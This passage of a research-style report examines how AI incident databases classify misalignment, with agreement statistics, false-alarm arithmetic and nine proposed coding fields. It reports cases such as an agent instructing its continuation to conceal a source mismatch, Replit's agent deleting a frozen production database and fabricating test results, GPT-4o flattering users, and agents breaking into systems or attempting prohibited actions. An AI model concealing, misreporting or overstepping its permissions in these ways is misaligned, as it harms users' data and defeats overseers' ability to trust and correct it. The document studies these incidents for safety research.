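The argument against such verbs is that they assume the motive a coder is supposed to establish. The OECD's summary attributed a cover-up to the agent, so a researcher could cite the entry as a documented case of deception, even though its only support was a sequence of events that the posts contradict. Words like "panicked" can also shift responsibility, because a story about an agent's state of mind makes it easy to forget to ask why the agent had access to a production database. One reader raised that question in the comments on Tom's Hardware's article, and another wondered whether the agent's actions were simply bugs.

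But cautious wording can make deception look like a series of slips. "Concealed" accurately describes what the GPT-5.6 Sol agent did when it told its continuation not to mention the mismatch in its sources. If an editor had seen only the final answer and written that the agent "incorrectly described its sources", the description would have been correct but would have omitted the most important fact, which is that the agent gave this instruction.

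Editors can often describe the behaviour without guessing at the motive. "The agent reported that the test had passed, although its log showed a failure" is as neutral as "incorrectly claimed" and much more useful, if someone has seen the log. The order of events matters just as much. The AIID's description of the Replit case mentions the deletion, then introduces the fake data and test results with "also", so readers can't tell that Lemkin complained about the fake data and results first.

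Recording who benefited from each false statement would also help. A merely careless agent should sometimes report a working test as broken and sometimes report a broken test as working. If nearly all of an agent's errors over many incidents made its own work look better, carelessness would be a poor explanation, although a general habit of optimism could produce the same pattern. By Lemkin's account, the fake reports and the misreported test made the agent's work look better than it was, while its false statement about recovery made the damage look worse.

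## How far coders agree

If two coders read the same reports and choose different causes, either one of them is wrong or the definitions allow both answers. Researchers have published a few figures on how often coders of AI incidents agree, but most concern harm or subject matter. Of the two tests that come closest to covering misalignment, one used 10 incidents and the other used 52 social media posts.

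### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of incidents to which two coders gave the same label. For rare labels it is misleading, because coders who hardly ever use a label will agree on nearly every incident by leaving it out. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had assigned each label the same number of times but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

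Suppose two coders read 200 incidents. Each marks 6 as misalignment, and they have 2 of those in common.

| | B: misalignment | B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: misalignment** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **A: something else** | 4 | 190 | 194 |
| **Total** | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 192 of 200 incidents, or 96%. By chance they would both choose misalignment in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of cases and both choose something else in 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.9418. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.31.

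Of the 10 incidents that at least one coder marked as misalignment, both coders marked only 2. Their totals would hide this disagreement, because each coder would report that 3% of incidents were misalignment. If coder B had never used the label, percentage agreement would have risen to 97% and kappa would have fallen to 0.

With so few positive cases, kappa is also unstable. If the coders had agreed on one positive case instead of two, kappa would have been 0.14, and if they had agreed on three, 0.48. Those values range from "slight" to "moderate" on a widely used scale, in which agreement is "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. These cut-offs are only conventions.

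For labels with a natural order, such as severity, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa should come with an uncertainty interval. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks for language models with a ranking based on incident reports, and gives a weighted kappa of 0.20 with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so the agreement could be due to chance. Because this kappa compares rankings of risks, it is not evidence about whether coders agree on individual incidents.

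### The MIT tracker's pilot

In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot test of the language-model labels in its AI Incident Tracker. The Initiative chose 10 incidents from the AIID, one from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified each incident independently, following the same instructions as the language model. They were to rely only on the raw reports. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels.

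The Initiative then compared eight models with that consensus. They were Claude Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using at the time), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Kimi K2.5, and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. The baseline was the two experts' agreement with each other before their discussion.

| Taxonomy | Ratings | Measure | Models compared with the experts' baseline |
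|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Weighted kappa | Several above it, most clearly Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa | Well below it; four of the eight scored less than zero |
| Causal (entity, intent, timing) | 30 | Exact match | All eight comfortably above it |
| Domain | 10 | Exact match | Most close to it, only Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly above |
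| Subdomain | 10 | Exact match | Some below it, by about one incident |

The experts agreed only moderately with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk levels. The Initiative attributes this to differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and taxonomies that require judgement.

To improve the results on the EU AI Act, the Initiative had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. The Initiative tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the clarifications combined, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' baseline on all five taxonomies. Since Opus 4.6 proposed the clarifications, they may suit it better than other models.

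The Initiative also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 repeated its labels most often, at 94% on average, and Haiku 4.5 least often, at 69%.

### What the causal result can support

The models scored highest on the causal taxonomy, which is surprising because its labels depend so much on interpretation. Exact match doesn't correct for chance, which is one reason the result is weaker than it looks. On the AIID's page of MIT labels, 71% of incidents have the entity "AI", 57% have the intent "unintentional" and 97% have the timing "post-deployment". A program that always gave those three answers would match about 75% of the labels on that page. The pilot's sample was more varied, so the share there could be different, but the timing field probably made high scores easy.

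The causal score also combines three fields, so good agreement on timing could hide poor agreement on intent. Only 10 of the 30 ratings concern intent, the field that matters most for misalignment.

The Initiative compared the models with the experts' consensus, but set the baseline by comparing the experts with each other, which is a harder test. Suppose a field has two values and each expert is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The experts will agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of incidents. If their discussion always leads them to the right answer, a model that is right only 70% of the time will beat that baseline, although it is less accurate than either expert. A fairer test would compare the model with each expert separately.

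The Initiative treats differences of one or two incidents as noise because the sample is so small. If a model matched the consensus on 8 of 10 incidents, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 44% to 97%. The pilot can therefore show that a model is failing badly, as several did on the EU AI Act, but it can't show that a model is reliable.

The test of 10 incidents probably didn't include any cases of misalignment. Two of the incidents came from the domain that covers misalignment, AI system safety, failures and limitations. In the AIID's older labels, 253 of the 261 incidents in that domain are in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. If the Initiative had drawn its two at random from those 261, the chance of getting at least one from another subdomain would have been about 6%.

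Finally, the Initiative tested its revised instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to revise them. It acknowledges this and plans a larger study, in which it will hold back some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

### Other checks on the tracker

More than a year earlier, Mylius had reported spot-checks of the tracker's first version. In roughly 20% of incidents, a severity rating may have differed by 1 or 2 points from what a human would have given. A few differed by much more, sometimes because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. He did not say how many incidents he checked, and he advised readers to treat the tracker's trends as illustrative. These checks concern harm, so they don't show how often the causal labels are wrong.

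MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* page now makes the stronger claim that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and lists an article as "forthcoming". If the new study resembles the pilot, that level of agreement could be a kappa of about 0.3 for severity. The pilot can't support the claim for the whole current scale, because the tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation as categories.

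*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test with more raters. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided whether incidents fitted either of two precisely worded questions, one about injuries or damage from self-driving cars and the other about chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. Three people rated a sample for the first question and four for the second. The table shows the average kappa over all pairs.

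| Decision | Cars: between people | Cars: model and people | Chatbots: between people | Chatbots: model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident fits the question | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| It involves the right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| It involves the right kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The model agreed with people on the overall decision more closely than people agreed with one another. But for cars, it was much worse than people at recognising the relevant harm, which the overall figure doesn't show. The pooled causal score in the MIT pilot could hide a weakness on intent in the same way.

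Mengesha and colleagues call their test a sanity check. They used one model and one run. One pair of raters for chatbots agreed so perfectly that Mengesha and colleagues suspect the rater had seen the model's labels. Their question was also about what happened rather than why, and people should agree on that more easily.

Agreement on the chatbot question was good, but it didn't produce a usable count. For 2025, the model found 12 incidents that fitted the question. Six were about individual people, three reported safety tests and three combined many cases, so the model's estimate of the number of harmful conversations ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

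### Databases with little or no published agreement data

CSET had the best procedure for measuring agreement, because two annotators coded every incident independently before anyone reviewed their labels. The AI Incident Database publishes individual annotators' labels as separate taxonomies, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. But nobody appears to have published an analysis of how often the annotators agreed.

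A researcher could measure agreement fairly quickly by matching the incidents that two annotators both coded and calculating kappa for each field. The most relevant fields record whether the coder could link the technology directly to the outcome and whether someone built or deployed the AI to do the harm. Percentage agreement would be useless for several other fields. According to the AI Incident Database, coders usually leave the field for abnormal operating conditions blank, so two coders could agree on almost every incident without ever identifying the same abnormal condition. The researcher would also need to check whether the annotators changed their public labels after peer review, since that would make agreement look better than it was.

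There seems to be no published agreement figure for the GMF taxonomy either. This gap is more serious because GMF coders infer technical causes that the reports often don't mention. Their "known" and "potential" labels record how confident one coder was, but don't measure whether different coders agree.

The OECD's description of how its monitor works gives no figure for accuracy or agreement. The same language models classify an event's summary and then its articles, so a match between the two steps is closer to self-consistency than to agreement between independent coders. The OECD could still publish how often the second step changed the first label. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a study of how to assess the severity of AI harms, used AIAAIC's data instead of the monitor's, partly because automated classification is often inconsistent in recording who was affected.

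*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a study of 499 incidents, doesn't report in its description of methods how often its two coders disagreed before they settled their differences. Discussion may well have improved the final labels, but readers can't tell which of the 14 failure modes the coders disagreed on most.

The only agreement result that bears directly on scheming comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, for which Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with two experts. They used the experts' consensus as the benchmark, so their test has the same weakness as MIT's. Two coders could also give the same post a 6 for different reasons, one because the evidence was strong and the other because the behaviour was serious.

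### Studies outside the main databases

Agreement can be much higher when coders have clear categories and good records. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examines failures in services that run trained models for users. Engineers assigned each of 156 failures to one of four root causes, using a rulebook that two raters had refined on a trial sample. A second round of labelling, covering 31 of the failures, matched the first in about 90% of cases (kappa 0.89). The causes were faults in infrastructure, configuration, software or operation, which an engineer can usually trace, and none required a judgement about a model's goals.

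*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports the same kappa of 0.89 for a different decision, which work tasks an incident involved. The two researchers were checking labels that a language model had already suggested, which probably made their answers more alike. Kappa between the model and their consensus was 0.76. It rose to 0.97 after the researchers refined the model's instructions, but they measured the improvement on the same 100 incidents, so part of the gain may not carry over to new incidents.

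Coders agree less when they need more judgement or background knowledge. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy for AI security incidents, coders disagreed most about harm, an area where two of the three had much less background. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, and the study recommends using language models only to support human coders. Agreement was also low in *Towards Safer Operations* (2023), where three people annotated 100 reports of high-pressure gas incidents and reached an average of 0.541 on a version of kappa for more than two coders. *AiCEF* (2022) reports much higher agreement, 0.98, for deciding whether a word in a cyberattack report names the attacker, the attack, the victim or none of these.

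These figures aren't directly comparable, because kappa depends on the number of categories and how common each one is. But the general pattern makes sense. People agree on words and tasks they can point to in a text, and reporters rarely write down a misaligned aim.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Coders who read the same article can agree by repeating its mistake. Two coders who relied on Anthropic's July account of its models' break-ins would probably both have coded the test's set-up as the cause, and Anthropic's reassessment in September would have cast doubt on both labels.

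The MIT pilot couldn't have detected this kind of error, because the experts had to rely on the raw reports. That rule was sensible for testing whether a model reads reports as people do, but if the reports are wrong, a model that agrees with the experts will be wrong too.

Coding rules can also produce agreement without evidence. In the study of 499 incidents, coders had to assume the worst when they couldn't tell whether harm had occurred. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed that this was the wrong choice and that the owner suffered greatly. Any two coders who followed the rule would agree, even if the dog had been dying. A model's consistency with itself is even weaker evidence, since a classifier that labeled every incident "unintentional" would be perfectly consistent.

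To measure coders' accuracy, researchers need incidents whose causes someone has established independently. They could take cases such as the attack on Hugging Face, give coders only the first week's press coverage, and compare the labels with what investigators found later. Few such cases exist, and companies probably investigate the most serious incidents first, so the results might not hold for ordinary ones. If the coder is a language model, its training data may include the later findings, so researchers would have to use incidents that came to light after that data ended.

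### False alarms when misalignment is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if it is looking for something rare. Suppose 1% of incidents are misalignment. A classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the true cases, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of the others alone. The share of flagged incidents that really are misalignment is:

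(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker covers 1,600 incidents, so on these assumptions 16 would be cases of misalignment. The classifier would find about 14 of them and wrongly flag another 79 incidents. Someone who counted the flags would report nearly six times as many cases as there were.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Incidents flagged out of 1,600 | Share of flags that are correct |
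|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 94 | 15% |
| 100% | 95% | 95 | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 30 | 48% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 16 | 90% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, but there is little gain from finding every true case. The developer of such a classifier should therefore worry most about ordinary failures that look like misalignment, such as a faulty command that happens to delete a log.

The total number of flags also can't show whether a rise over time comes from more misalignment or from less accurate coding. If the true share of misalignment doubled from 1% to 2%, flags would rise by only about 15%. If the true share stayed the same but specificity slipped from 95% to 94%, perhaps because someone had switched to a new model, flags would rise by about 17%.

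The Observatory searches for something even rarer. Its model scored 183,420 posts and gave 895 of them (about 0.5%) a score of 5 or more. If it wrongly gave one in every 400 irrelevant posts a score that high, those errors would make up about half of the 895. A test on 52 posts can't rule this out, because a model that made no false alarms in the test could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt should reduce false alarms, but by an unknown amount.

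A random sample is a poor way to validate a classifier for such rare cases. To include 50 examples of misalignment at a rate of 1%, researchers would need about 5,000 incidents, three times as many as the tracker holds. They would have to add suspected cases deliberately, then correct for the higher share of misalignment in the test set. If half the test incidents were misalignment, about 95% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 15% in the full database.

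Which errors to avoid also depends on how the classifications will be used. Allmendinger and colleagues faced a similar choice when they used a language model to decide whether two records described the same incident. They told it to keep records separate in doubtful cases, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. For misalignment, a classifier could reasonably flag too many incidents if people then read every flagged one. Reading 94 of them would take perhaps a few days, although for many, the reports may not contain enough evidence to determine whether misalignment was involved.

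## Fields that would separate capability failure from goal-directed behaviour

Coders are unlikely to agree about misalignment if their forms have no place for evidence of it. Several published proposals would have databases record some of this evidence. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, distinguish an incident's observable characteristics from its underlying factors, and argue that researchers can find the underlying factors only if databases record the observable characteristics in detail. Their model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which holds more than a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and other staff. For AI incidents, they also want longer timelines that include changes to the data and any retraining.

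### What existing proposals would capture

Wei and Heim's 2025 paper on general-purpose AI covers how to organise incident reporting, not what each report should contain. It lists seven design choices: the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report arrives. A regulator could make all seven choices without recording why an AI system behaved as it did.

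Their evidence on collecting reports from several groups is still relevant to causes. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports in a US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, and add information to another 7% that others also reported. In an AI incident, the user knows what they asked for, the deployer knows what permissions the agent had, and usually only the developer knows how it trained the model.

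Under the European Commission's template for serious incidents, companies first say what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and give a definitive cause only in a final report, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Staged reporting would have suited Anthropic's break-ins, since the company revised its explanation within six weeks. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers. A company could answer both the question about what went wrong and the one about its cause by writing that its agent malfunctioned.

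*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* includes 30 fields, one of which is for causes. For networks such as telecoms and power, the permitted causes are misconfiguration, errors in predictive maintenance, security vulnerabilities and human-related errors. Suppose an agent running a power grid suppressed alarms because training had rewarded it for doing so. A coder would probably choose "human-related errors", which includes design flaws, so the case would be coded the same way as an engineer's oversight.

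*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and similar systems. (Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.) It records whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced output on which a person acted, and whether an adversary triggered the event. In 82 records the agent acted and there was no adversary, which makes them a good shortlist for anyone looking for misalignment. But the registry's term for events without an adversary, "safety failure", covers both a faulty command and an agent that worked around a block. Its "rogue agents" label covers both deceptive behaviour outside an agent's authorised scope and agents that an attacker is operating.

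Ezell and colleagues list more specific causes. Under errors in decision-making, they have separate entries for misinterpreting what the user or developer wanted and for choosing or ranking goals wrongly, which is close to the distinction a coder needs. Their list of causes in training is less helpful, because a single entry covers both failing to learn the intended goal and failing to learn the intended capability.

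The most precise treatment of persistence comes from Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. He divides an agent's work into attempts. An attempt can end the work in three ways: the agent completes the task as approved, stops safely by declaring the task impossible or asking a person, or causes an effect outside its permitted scope. Otherwise the agent continues, sometimes after something has blocked it. The probability of an out-of-scope effect at a given attempt is

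e = a × b

where a is the probability that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the probability that the environment lets it succeed. In one experiment Bouke cites, agents tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. A database that recorded only completed actions would have missed half of the runs in which an agent tried.

Public reports rarely contain the information needed to separate capability failure from goal-directed behaviour. Bouke audited 22 incidents and found nine in which he could not tell whether the agent could have finished its task within its permissions. Five reports did not mention whether the agent tried to stop. In one test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration prevented it from doing so, and it tried to give up seven more times. A coder who knew only that the agent had carried on would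 have recorded it as persistent.

In Bouke's scheme, an out-of-scope action counts the same whatever the agent's intent. The accounting firm's agent would have caused an out-of-scope effect whether it wrote a faulty command or deliberately destroyed incriminating logs.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) is one of two proposals that name aims, though it is designed for assessing models, not for coding incidents. It lists five "misaligned motives": curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI, and sycophancy. It defines sycophancy as seeking approval at the expense of truthfulness, so a coder who used this list for the GPT-4o update could not record the flattery as just a stylistic habit.

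*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety-engineering method for working out in advance how a system might cause a loss. It separates a faulty reward from a different aim that the model forms during training and that pre-release tests don't reveal. This distinction is worth copying, although a coder would need the developer's records to apply it.

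### The AIID's conditions for new taxonomies

Anyone who wants to add such fields to the AI Incident Database (AIID) has to satisfy the seven principles in its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025). Definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes about classification, and categories should describe incidents without blaming anyone. A new taxonomy should not largely duplicate an existing one or have an unwieldy number of categories. The policy also favours organisations that will maintain their taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents, which matters because CSET and the GMF coders both seem to have nearly stopped doing so. Other conditions cover expertise, licensing and machine-readable formats.

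The policy gives strong preference to taxonomies with peer review or academic validation, but it doesn't require a test of whether coders agree. So a taxonomy could be accepted because its definitions look clear, even if coders later apply them differently.

### Nine illustrative fields

The fields below illustrate how a database could combine the useful parts of these proposals and avoid some of the problems with existing labels. No database uses this set, and nobody has tested it. Coders would fill in the fields for one action at a time, so if an agent deleted data and then misreported the deletion, the incident would have two entries. Coders could enter "unknown" in any field.

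| Field | Permitted values | Confusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Requested the action; left it open; forbade it (with the wording and who gave it) | Calling an action "unintended" without specifying by whom |
| Behaviour | A dated list of actions and statements, without motives | Treating "lied" or "panicked" as an observation |
| Ability shown | Yes or no, for the same task in similar conditions | Assuming that a system couldn't do a task because it didn't do it |
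| Persistence | Changed its method to reach the same outcome; repeated the same action; stopped or asked; tried to stop but could not; met no obstacle | Mistaking a loop or a failed attempt to stop for pursuit of an aim |
| Concealment | Withheld or altered information it had; made a false statement for unclear reasons; reported accurately | Treating every false report as a cover-up, or every cover-up as a slip |
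| Level of cause claimed | Behaviour; deployment; training (several allowed, with who claims each) | Assuming that a correct explanation at one level rules out the others |
| Evidence | Press account; user's account; system's later statement; developer's account; log; repeated runs; training records | Counting ten articles based on one post as ten pieces of evidence |
| Rival explanations | A list, each marked "open" or "ruled out", with the evidence that would decide it | Treating the first plausible cause as the only one |
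| Confidence | Low, medium or high | Confusing strong evidence with serious harm |

The coder would record the type of evidence separately for each value. For instance, a log might show which command an agent ran, while the only evidence of why the agent ran it is a statement it made afterwards.

Confidence would be high if someone had ruled out every rival explanation, and medium if the remaining rivals fit the evidence clearly less well. It would be low if they fit less well but all the evidence came from one party.

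### A decision rule

After filling in the fields, the coder would choose one of three labels:

- "Capability failure" applies if a log, repeated runs or the developer's records show a specific mistake or a lack of ability, and show no sign that the system worked around obstacles towards another outcome or concealed anything.
- "Goal-directed" applies if the same kinds of evidence show that the system changed its method to reach an outcome despite an obstacle, or that it withheld or altered information in a way that served an outcome. The harmful action must have helped to bring about that outcome.
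- "Undetermined" applies in every other case. The coder must choose it if the only evidence of an aim is a journalist's wording or the system's own later explanation, or if a rival explanation from the other category fits the evidence equally well.

The condition about the harmful action is needed because capable agents routinely change their methods. An agent trying several ways to repair a program might delete a folder through a typing error. The agent was pursuing a repair, but the deletion did not help with it, so the deletion is a capability failure.

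The rule correctly classifies both tests of the simulated agent that learned to follow its partner, as a capability failure when the agent got stuck and as goal-directed behaviour when it followed a misleading partner.

Goal-directed behaviour is not necessarily misaligned. If the instruction field reads "requested", the case may be misuse. Cases where someone forbade the action are the best candidates for misalignment. If the instruction left the action open, people will probably continue to disagree about whether the case counts as misalignment.

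Lack of ability doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour, because a system that can't do its task may look for another way to succeed. Bouke reports that in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, tasks no model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' unauthorised message board as tasks that some model had solved.

### The fields applied to Replit and GPT-4o

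In the table below, "empty" means public accounts do not support any value. The Replit case needs at least two entries, one for the deletion and one for the earlier false reports.

| Field | Replit: deletion | Replit: earlier false reports | GPT-4o: flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Forbade it (user) | Empty | Forbade it (developer's written rules) |
| Behaviour | Ran a command that removed live data | Supplied invented data and misreported a test | Praised poor plans and endorsed harmful decisions |
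| Ability shown | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Persistence | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Concealment | Reported accurately, but only when asked | False statements for unclear reasons | Empty |
| Level of cause claimed | Deployment (SaaStr) | Empty | Training (OpenAI) |
| Evidence | User's posts; agent's later statements | User's posts | Users' posts; developer's account |
| Rival explanations, all open | Lost track of the freeze; did not count the command as a change; training rewarded finishing tasks | Ordinary placeholder data; training rewarded apparent success | Habit of style; pursuit of approval |
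| Confidence | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Label | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The ability and persistence fields are empty in all three columns, and persistence is one of the two fields that can establish goal-directed behaviour. Bouke codes what appears to be the same Replit deletion as a case in which the agent did not stop. But failing to stop doesn't show that the agent worked around an obstacle, and without the session log nobody can tell whether it met one. OpenAI's hopes for GPT-4o's new system prompt don't show that the model could give balanced answers.

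The GPT-4o column also shows that a coder may not be able to choose a label even when the cause is well documented. A faulty reward could have taught the model either to seek approval or only to write effusive replies, so the coder would still have to answer "undetermined".

Kumar and colleagues found similar gaps across their registry. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether safeguards worked, and the field for tool access is "unknown" in every record. Some gaps may become permanent. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, so an investigator who waits for press coverage to settle may ask for the logs too late.

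### Cost, false precision and mixed cases

Nine fields take longer to complete than one label. At 20 minutes per incident, coding the 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker would take about 530 hours. Coders could avoid most of this work by first checking whether the system took a harmful action that its user had not requested, which would exclude deepfake fraud and most other misuse. If a quarter of the incidents remained, roughly the share the tracker attributes to failures of AI systems, coding them would take about 130 hours.

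Coders could also check first for a documented mistake, persistence and concealment. If the reports have no evidence of any of the three, coders would label the incident "undetermined" and could leave the other fields for later. It is harder to avoid the work of reopening old records when a developer publishes new findings.

False precision is a more serious objection. A completed form looks like the result of an investigation, even if the coder guessed half the values. Requiring a type of evidence for each value would help, but people will still quote the totals. A database should therefore publish a range with every count, as Kumar and colleagues do for one of their uncertain fields. Among the records in which an agent acted, they coded 33% as involving real harm. They then reassigned every record in which the agent's role was debatable, first to minimise that share and then to maximise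 it, which gave 27% and 42%.

The range for goal-directed behaviour would be much wider. Suppose coders labelled 200 incidents and found 30 capability failures, 6 cases of goal-directed behaviour and 164 undetermined. The share of goal-directed cases could then be anything from 3% to 85%. This range would be of little use for policy, but reporting it would discourage people from quoting the 3% as a measurement.

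Some behaviour fits the labels for both capability failure and goal-directed behaviour. In OpenAI's dashboard case, the model broke into an organisation's internal systems and still got all five answers wrong. Recording the break-in and the wrong answers as separate entries solves this problem, because they are different actions.

Coding is harder when both labels fit a single action. Suppose the accounting firm's agent misread "old files", found that some were locked, and changed the permissions to delete them. It misunderstood the request and then skilfully pursued the wrong result. Under the rule, coders would label this goal-directed, and the instruction field would show that the firm's wording was ambiguous. A researcher counting misalignment might exclude the case, while one studying whether agents respect locks would include it. Some people will still find the label unfair to an agent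 that was trying to follow instructions. A fourth label for mixed cases might satisfy them, but coders could too easily use it to avoid difficult decisions.

### A trial of the fields

A trial could test whether the fields improve agreement by giving different coders the same incidents with different forms and different evidence. Researchers might choose 40 incidents for which a developer or outside investigator later published logs or detailed findings. Sixteen coders would work in four groups of four:

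| | First week's press coverage only | Press coverage and later findings |
|---|---|---|
| **Short definitions of the three labels** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Nine fields and the decision rule** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Each coder would label all 40 incidents, which would take about 13 hours at 20 minutes each. Researchers would then calculate kappa for the six pairs of coders in each group and compare the groups' averages. They would also calculate it for each field, to find which definitions coders apply least consistently.

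The trial should measure more than agreement, because coders could agree by answering "undetermined" every time. Before the trial, a separate panel should read the later findings and decide, without using either form, which explanations those findings rule out. If the fields work, coders who see only press coverage should choose fewer labels that the panel has ruled out, and coders who also see the findings should agree more often on a definite label. If the second group still answers "undetermined" in most cases, the rule is too strict.

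Coders must not see one another's answers. In the Agent Incident Registry, a second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement figure. Before the trial starts, the coders should practise on other incidents, and researchers should revise any unclear definitions. Some disagreement would probably remain even then, as Paeth and colleagues found with CSET's annotators.

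With only 40 incidents, the trial could detect a large improvement but might miss a modest one. Some coders will recognise famous cases such as the attack on Hugging Face. Coders should therefore say which incidents they already knew, and researchers should repeat the analysis without those. Even if the fields worked well in the trial, researchers would still need to test them on ordinary incidents, where the correct answer may often be "undetermined".
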